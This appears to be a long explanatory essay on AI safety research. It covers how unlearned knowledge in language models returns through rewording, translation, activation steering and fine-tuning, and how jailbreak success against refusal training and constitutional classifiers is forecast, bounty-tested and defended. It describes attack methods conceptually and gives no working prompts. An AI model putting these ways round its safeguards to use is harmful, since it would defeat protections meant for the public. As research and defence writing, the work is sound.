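The researchers used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper "Who's Harry Potter?", trains the model to replace specific answers with generic ones. GA+KL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs. Before unlearning, the models answered higher-scoring questions correctly more often, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, the correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject.

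Shah and colleagues suggest that WHP hides an association without removing it, while GA+KL damages weights shared by many related facts, so the best-connected facts are damaged most. To test for a causal effect, they reworded questions to name more or fewer related things without changing what was being asked. After WHP, adding names to low-scoring questions raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 69 percent, and removing names from high-scoring questions lowered it from 74 to 12 percent. After GA+KL, adding names lowered the share from 13 to 4 percent, and removing them raised it from 37 to 62 percent.

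Extra names can give away part of the answer, which might explain the increase after WHP but can't explain why the same kind of change had the opposite effect after GA+KL. Other results fit poorly with the proposed explanation of GA+KL. Before the rewriting, questions with high entanglement scores got more correct answers than those with low scores, 37 percent against 13, although the correlation was supposed to be negative. Questions phrased as coming from an official had the highest scores on average, so they too should have worked worse after GA+KL. Yet this phrasing raised recall in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points.

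The study shows that the wording around a question strongly affects whether an unlearned fact returns, but its explanation for this is less well supported. The entanglement score may still help developers decide what to test, because they can calculate it before any unlearning. Combined with the unlearning method, the size of the model and other details, the score predicted fairly well which questions would get correct answers.

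### Asking in another language

A translated question can have no words in common with the original, so it is a good test of whether unlearning affects a fact or only one way of asking for it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught a model TOFU's facts about authors in one language, then trained it to say it didn't know the facts about two of those authors. The table gives scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, with questions in the language it learned the facts in. The last two columns are derived from the average changes Xiang and colleagues report.

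| Language of learning | Before unlearning | After unlearning in the same language | After unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 4 | 44 |
| German | 90 | 4 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 5 | 82 |

Unlearning in English roughly halved recall in Turkish and German, which use the same alphabet, but had little or no effect on recall in Russian and Chinese. For facts learned in one language, a developer who unlearns them only in English could get an excellent result on English questions and leave most of the cues in the other language working. Results might differ for facts that a model has read in several languages.

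A model can score low in another language even when the question brings back the fact. Before unlearning, the model that had learned about the authors in English scored 11 on German questions. When the researchers told it to answer in English, its score on the same questions rose by 61 points. The model could evidently recall the facts from a German question but had trouble expressing them in German.

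### Reversing the suppression inside the model

Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after unlearning and found that they differed mainly in the later layers. This suggested that the model still retrieved the facts and that unlearning blocked them before they reached the output. To test this, they made a second copy of the model forget different authors and recorded the average shift in its activations. If unlearning mostly adds a general signal not to answer, the shift should be similar whichever authors the model has to forget. They then reversed this shift in the original unlearned model while it answered questions about the two authors it had supposedly forgotten.

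In Qwen2.5-7B, this direction restored over half of the lost performance in English, and in Gemma2-9B it restored about 90 percent of the unlearned knowledge. It came only from English questions but also brought back some of the answers in the other languages. Random directions of the same size had much smaller and less consistent effects.

This is stronger evidence that the facts are still stored than a successful prompt would be, because a prompt can contain a hint, narrow down the possibilities or let the model work out the answer from other knowledge. The direction is the same for every question, and the researchers calculated it without using the forgotten facts. It can't contain 40 different answers about two authors, so the answers must come from the weights. The image-classifier experiment in the first section gave weaker evidence because it put back features of the forgotten class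 itself.

The percentages are upper limits because the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention on the forgotten questions to get the best result. They had also added the facts by fine-tuning, and facts from a model's original training may respond differently. The result doesn't prove that a suitable prompt exists for each fact. It supports the first premise, that the weights still hold the item, more directly than the second, that there are too many cues to list.

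### Harmless training that revives answers

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning, for reasons unrelated to the forgotten material. Researchers had found that this can bring the forgotten answers back, and mostly assumed that the new training data had to be on a related subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that sentence form matters more than subject.

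Researchers made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors from the TOFU benchmark, using gradient ascent, NPO or a method called SCRUB, and tested whether it could still give the authors' full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names, whichever method had been used to remove them. When the model had been trained to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set brought back no names, even though the authors' names appeared in it, while the second brought names back after a few updates.

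The answers all contained a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Gradient ascent had suppressed the phrase more than the names, so when fine-tuning on other authors restored the phrase, the old names came back too. In an earlier benchmark about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text had revived forgotten answers about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

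This also suggested a remedy. Before unlearning, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the questions in many ways, so that the model could not succeed by suppressing a single phrase. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, fine-tuning on the names of other authors brought back none of the unlearned answers. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, scoring 0.41 for matching the correct answers about authors it was supposed to remember, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. The lower score suggests that much of the apparent forgetting with the original questions was general damage to the model.

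The result resembles the finding in the section on facts that a model trained on many question formats can recall a fact in new ones. Varied training seems to make both learning and unlearning generalize more widely. A patch trained on many wordings can therefore cover far more cues than one trained on many near-copies of the same question, which weakens the third premise for this kind of patch.

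Other methods also resist revival to some degree. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not return when three models unlearned further topics. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a harsher test, retraining models on the forgotten material. Models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered the answers. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but not as much as retraining without the data did. Any model can learn a fact from the original text, so the relevant measure is how much faster an unlearned model does so than one that never knew the fact.

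### Leaving the data out from the start

If a model never learns an item, there is nothing to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strongest filter removed any document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8 to 9 percent of the collection. A milder version used a second program to restore harmless documents in the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

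The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, they scored at chance when they judged each answer separately and somewhat better when they saw all the options together. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material.

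The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, but they think a shortage of good training data would limit an attacker more than the cost of computing.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt contained it. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with information supplied in the prompt. The study used fairly weak models and multiple-choice questions, so the same filtering might work less well for larger models that can infer more from the remaining data.

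O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. This matches the earlier contrast between a house number, which few documents contain, and the patterns found in most text.

### Copying only the outputs into a new model

Filtering comes too late for a model that already exists. Lee and colleagues therefore tested distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. They first unlearned a skill in the teacher, then trained a student that started from random weights on the teacher's predictions. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the texts used for training. If the teacher still gives an unlearned answer, but only to an unusual prompt missing from those texts, the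 student will probably never learn it.

In tests with Korean and arithmetic, the students regained the forgotten skill much more slowly than their teachers did, sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. The result depended on how well the teacher had forgotten. After RMU, the arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8 percent of multiplication and division problems, and it solved only 62 percent of the addition and subtraction problems, a skill it was supposed to keep. Its student was less resistant to relearning than the students of better teachers.

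Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)θ(unlearned) + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α controls how much of the old weights are kept. With α = 0 the old weights are unchanged, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from random weights. More damage made the forgetting more durable, but the repair required more computing power. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power and needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

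These figures come from small models built for the experiment. The method also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security in Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters, but it lowered the model's average score on a general knowledge test by almost 5 percent. Some other methods balanced forgetting and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues think they repaired Gemma-2-2B with too little text, only 0.015 percent of the amount in its original training data.

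## Refused requests: estimating how many prompts succeed

Filtering and unlearning suit material that a developer can separate from the rest of what a model knows. Much harmful knowledge is hard to separate because it also has legitimate uses, such as chemistry that both students and poisoners use. Developers therefore mostly leave it in place and train the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal is suppression, so the first premise of the argument against patching usually holds. The number of prompts that still get an answer is less certain. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal.

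Researchers can estimate the chance that a prompt from a particular source succeeds, but they cannot count the successful prompts as they can count the states around a Hopfield memory. No formula describes where these prompts lie, and a prompt that fails once may succeed on the hundredth attempt. The chance of success also depends heavily on the source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make twelve models consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates vary substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts.

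### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures among many thousands of prompts from a test of a few hundred. If none of the test prompts produces a harmful answer, they can't extrapolate from a count of failures. But each prompt still has some probability of producing a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, and this is higher for some prompts than for others.

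Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches:

P(elicitation probability ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n

Among 1,000 random prompts, the highest elicitation probability is typically near Q(1,000). A test of that size gives a rough estimate of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) requires a forecast.

The first step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

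which spreads out the tiny probabilities. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and one half has 0.37. Now let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare events, shows that the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family. In that case the logarithm of S is nearly a straight line for high scores:

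ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. If q(n) is the score that corresponds to Q(n), then by definition a share 1/n of all prompts lies above it, so

−ln n = a q(n) + b

q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting the score back into a probability gives

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−q(n)))

The last step of the published derivation has a sign error: ln n − b should be ln n + b. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct form in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

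In the forecast, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, or by a third, and it should shrink by a third again at each further step. The next values are 2.67 and 1.78, so one prompt in 10,000 should reach 0.2 percent and one in 100,000 should reach 1.7 percent. In this example a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. With the wrong sign, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 99.6 percent. The published forecasts are accurate, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

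### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological, and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They discarded queries that already contained the key word of the answer, so that no query supplied what it was meant to retrieve. In the main tests they used two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of those models from before assistant training, all long superseded. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any answers.

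They then made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity | Line through the highest scores | Normal distribution |
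|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen cutoff | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a developer has to plan for an occasional very large error. Underestimates are the dangerous errors. The method produced them 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution.

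The specific sentence is only one of many ways a model can give the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key word anywhere in them. They concentrated on substances for which no query in a first test had reached an elicitation probability of one half. When the highest probability was below one half in the small set of queries but above it in the larger set, the forecasts correctly predicted this 75 percent of the time.

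Low probabilities take many samples to estimate. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, 500 samples will contain no harmful answer about 95 percent of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gets a usable estimate from 500 samples by drawing them from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions.

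It is harder to ensure that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be most dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a failure that occurs on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none that cause it, while ten billion prompts in normal use would contain about a hundred. If these prompts differ in kind from the rest, the line through the highest test scores describes only the rest, and the forecast is too low. The line may also bend beyond the range of the test.

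Both problems can occur with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example it was too low by a factor of about 60.

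Researchers suggest changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly used a small set of prompts to forecast the highest scores in a large set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error, while preventing it from reducing the error by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risks about as much as training directly against them.

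Such training makes the forecast more reliable for the kinds of prompt used in the training, but people looking for a way around a refusal will move on to other kinds. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study users who adapt, or any other difference between test prompts and later ones.

### Blocking the worst prompts

Blocking the most dangerous prompts helps a developer more when those prompts account for more of the total risk. Suppose 100,000 prompts arrive in a day. Ten have an elicitation probability of 10 percent, and the rest all have the same, much lower probability. The table shows the chance of at least one harmful answer that day, before and after the developer blocks the ten.

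| Elicitation probability of the other prompts | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1 million | 68% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 65% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the ordinary prompts alone would produce about five harmful answers a day, so the ten patches barely reduce the risk. In the last row, the same patches remove nearly all of it. The highest elicitation probability is 10 percent in every row, so a developer who knows only the worst prompts can't tell which row applies. Jones and colleagues found cases like the first row, where the total risk was high although no single query had a high elicitation probability.

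The forecast in the earlier example falls between these extremes. If its line holds, the ten most dangerous of 100,000 prompts produce more than half of the expected harmful answers. Blocking them would also slow down a determined user, since the best remaining prompt would work about once in 500 attempts instead of once in 60. However, a program can easily make 500 attempts.

These calculations assume that the developer blocks prompts that people will send. In the forecasting experiments, the later queries were new samples from the same source. A developer who blocked the exact wording of every dangerous test query would have barely reduced the risk from the later ones, just as filters around known cues missed most other cues in the Hopfield network. Exact blocking works better when people copy prompts from each other, because a few wordings can account for much of the traffic.

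### A theorem about long prompts

Better refusal training lowers the elicitation probabilities of many prompts at once. But Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves a behavior with any nonzero probability, some prompt will bring it out.

They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two parts:

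P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

so a prompt that is much more typical of the bad component than of the good one shifts the model towards bad behavior.

The theorem assumes that the two components stay distinguishable. In a text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must raise log(P₋(s)/P₊(s)) by more than some fixed β on average, however long the text already is. The ratio then grows roughly like e^(βk) after k sentences, which is eventually enough to overcome any α above zero, however small.

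The theorem also needs a measure of behavior. Every sentence gets a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and the bad component's average score must be at most some negative number γ after any prompt. Then for every ε above zero there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is long enough:

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Experiments with the Llama family suggested values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences. Making the behavior initially a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9/β sentences, which is at most about one and a half for β in this range. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that refusal training makes the bad component rarer but easier to distinguish, which means a higher β and therefore a shorter prompt.

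These values are uncertain because nobody can extract the two components from a real model. The researchers used a copy of Llama 2 fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋, and they studied traits such as agreeableness, not dangerous instructions. The score also applies only to the next sentence, and a model can produce one bad sentence without giving complete and correct instructions.

The theorem doesn't apply if the developer has removed the behavior (so α is zero), if the two components become indistinguishable as the prompt gets longer, or if some prompts make the bad component behave well. Limiting prompt length could in principle help prevent the behavior, but a limit of seven sentences would be very strict.

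Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues extend it to show that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from the bad component work. The bad component may produce only a tiny fraction of all text, so this result doesn't imply that most long prompts work. If prompts came from the model's own distribution P, the weight of the bad component after a prompt would average exactly α, so at most a share 2α of those prompts could raise that weight to one half or more. With ln(1/α) = 18, that limit is about one prompt in 33 million.

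But users don't draw their prompts from P. Most people will never write anything close to a suitable prompt, while someone who searches systematically may find one quickly. Wolf and colleagues report that they could use their stand-in to find prompts that worked on Llama 2. The theorem therefore supports the claim that some cue still works after suppression, but it can't provide the probability in use that the fourth premise requires.

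### Generalizing from one example

The blocking calculations assumed that each patch stops only the prompts on a list. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested patches meant to cover far more prompts. They assumed that a developer can't foresee every jailbreak but can notice some successful ones and react quickly.

The researchers used six known types of jailbreak against three models, including GPT-4o. For each type, they gave the defense as few as one successful example, and another language model wrote about 1,000 variations aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained a classifier on these variations and harmless prompts, then used it to screen every incoming prompt.

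After the defense was given one example of each type of jailbreak, the success rate of new jailbreaks of those types fell by a factor of more than 240. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of each type, with no examples of these given to the defense, and their success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless prompts hardly increased.

One of the four other defenses compared with this classifier used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the known jailbreaks. It did nearly as well as the best defenses on jailbreaks of the same types but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. A patch that depends on the surface of the text covers less than one that learns what the examples have in common. More variations also made the classifier much better.

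These results contradict the third premise, that each prompt patch covers only a small part of the cues, at least for a patch trained this way. Training against single backdoor triggers had a similar effect inside the model, disabling other triggers that shared no words with them. But the altered jailbreaks were still variants of known ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an entirely new type. A developer also has to notice the first successful jailbreak, and for some kinds of harm even one may be unacceptable.

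### Classifiers trained on a description

A developer can also start from a description of the forbidden content instead of examples of failure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. Its "constitution" is a list of permitted and restricted topics in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring dangerous chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise them. The developers then train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

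This resembles the single rule that blocked every working string in the password example, but the description is much less exact here, so the classifiers produce both false positives and false negatives.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a field. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused far too many harmless requests.

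A later version was more practical. In an automated test using jailbreaks it had not been trained on, the success rate fell from 86 percent without classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers increased refusals in normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant in a bug bounty program found a universal jailbreak against the first generation.

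With a success rate of 4.4 percent per attempt, a user who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that detects one disguise will probably detect it every time, so the chance could be much lower for someone who keeps repeating the same idea.

### The second generation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the first generation of classifiers judged the input and the output separately, so it could miss conversations that look harmless in each half but not as a whole. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, they added a less demanding first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier.

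The first stage of the final system is a probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activations. The model has to compute those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5 percent of conversations to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more than either did alone.

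Paid testers attacked each version with eight forbidden questions. In the table, a strategy counts as a serious failure if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Refusals in normal traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
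| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly reduces the extra computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1 percent of the computing needed to run the model. The improvement in safety is less certain because there were so few failures. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The tests also differed in the models protected, the questions and the rewards.

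Testers found no universal jailbreak against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. The two-stage version without a probe had also passed this test, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Jailbreaks that evade a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two types on Claude Opus 4 with a test of difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and to 49 percent with the other. Worse answers are less useful for a complicated task, but the gap between the two scores suggests that somebody could find a type that lowers the score less.

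Even a refusal rate of 0.05 percent amounts to 500,000 refusals per billion requests. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous, at least 98 percent of those refusals would affect harmless users. A developer could block more jailbreaks by lowering the threshold for refusal, but would then refuse more harmless users.

### What it costs to find a failure

Developers' tests of their own systems are hard to compare. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, therefore ran the same attacks against four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It sent several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

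It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was below $300. These figures apply to each company's whole set of safeguards, including refusal training, so they don't isolate the effect of classifiers. They also assume an attacker with little expertise. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

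The cost of finding a failure usefully supplements the elicitation probability because it accounts for people who search for failures. It also shows that the same kinds of prompt can be cheap to find for one model and expensive for another. FAR.AI argues that the weaker models could close the gap with defenses that other companies already use.

Tests for universal jailbreaks can miss narrower failures, which may still be serious. In June 2026 a jailbreak of an Anthropic model led the US government to act. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". A universal jailbreak matters most to someone who needs many answers, for example to complete a long technical process. If one answer is enough to cause harm, a system can pass every test for universal jailbreaks and still have an unacceptable aggregate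 risk.
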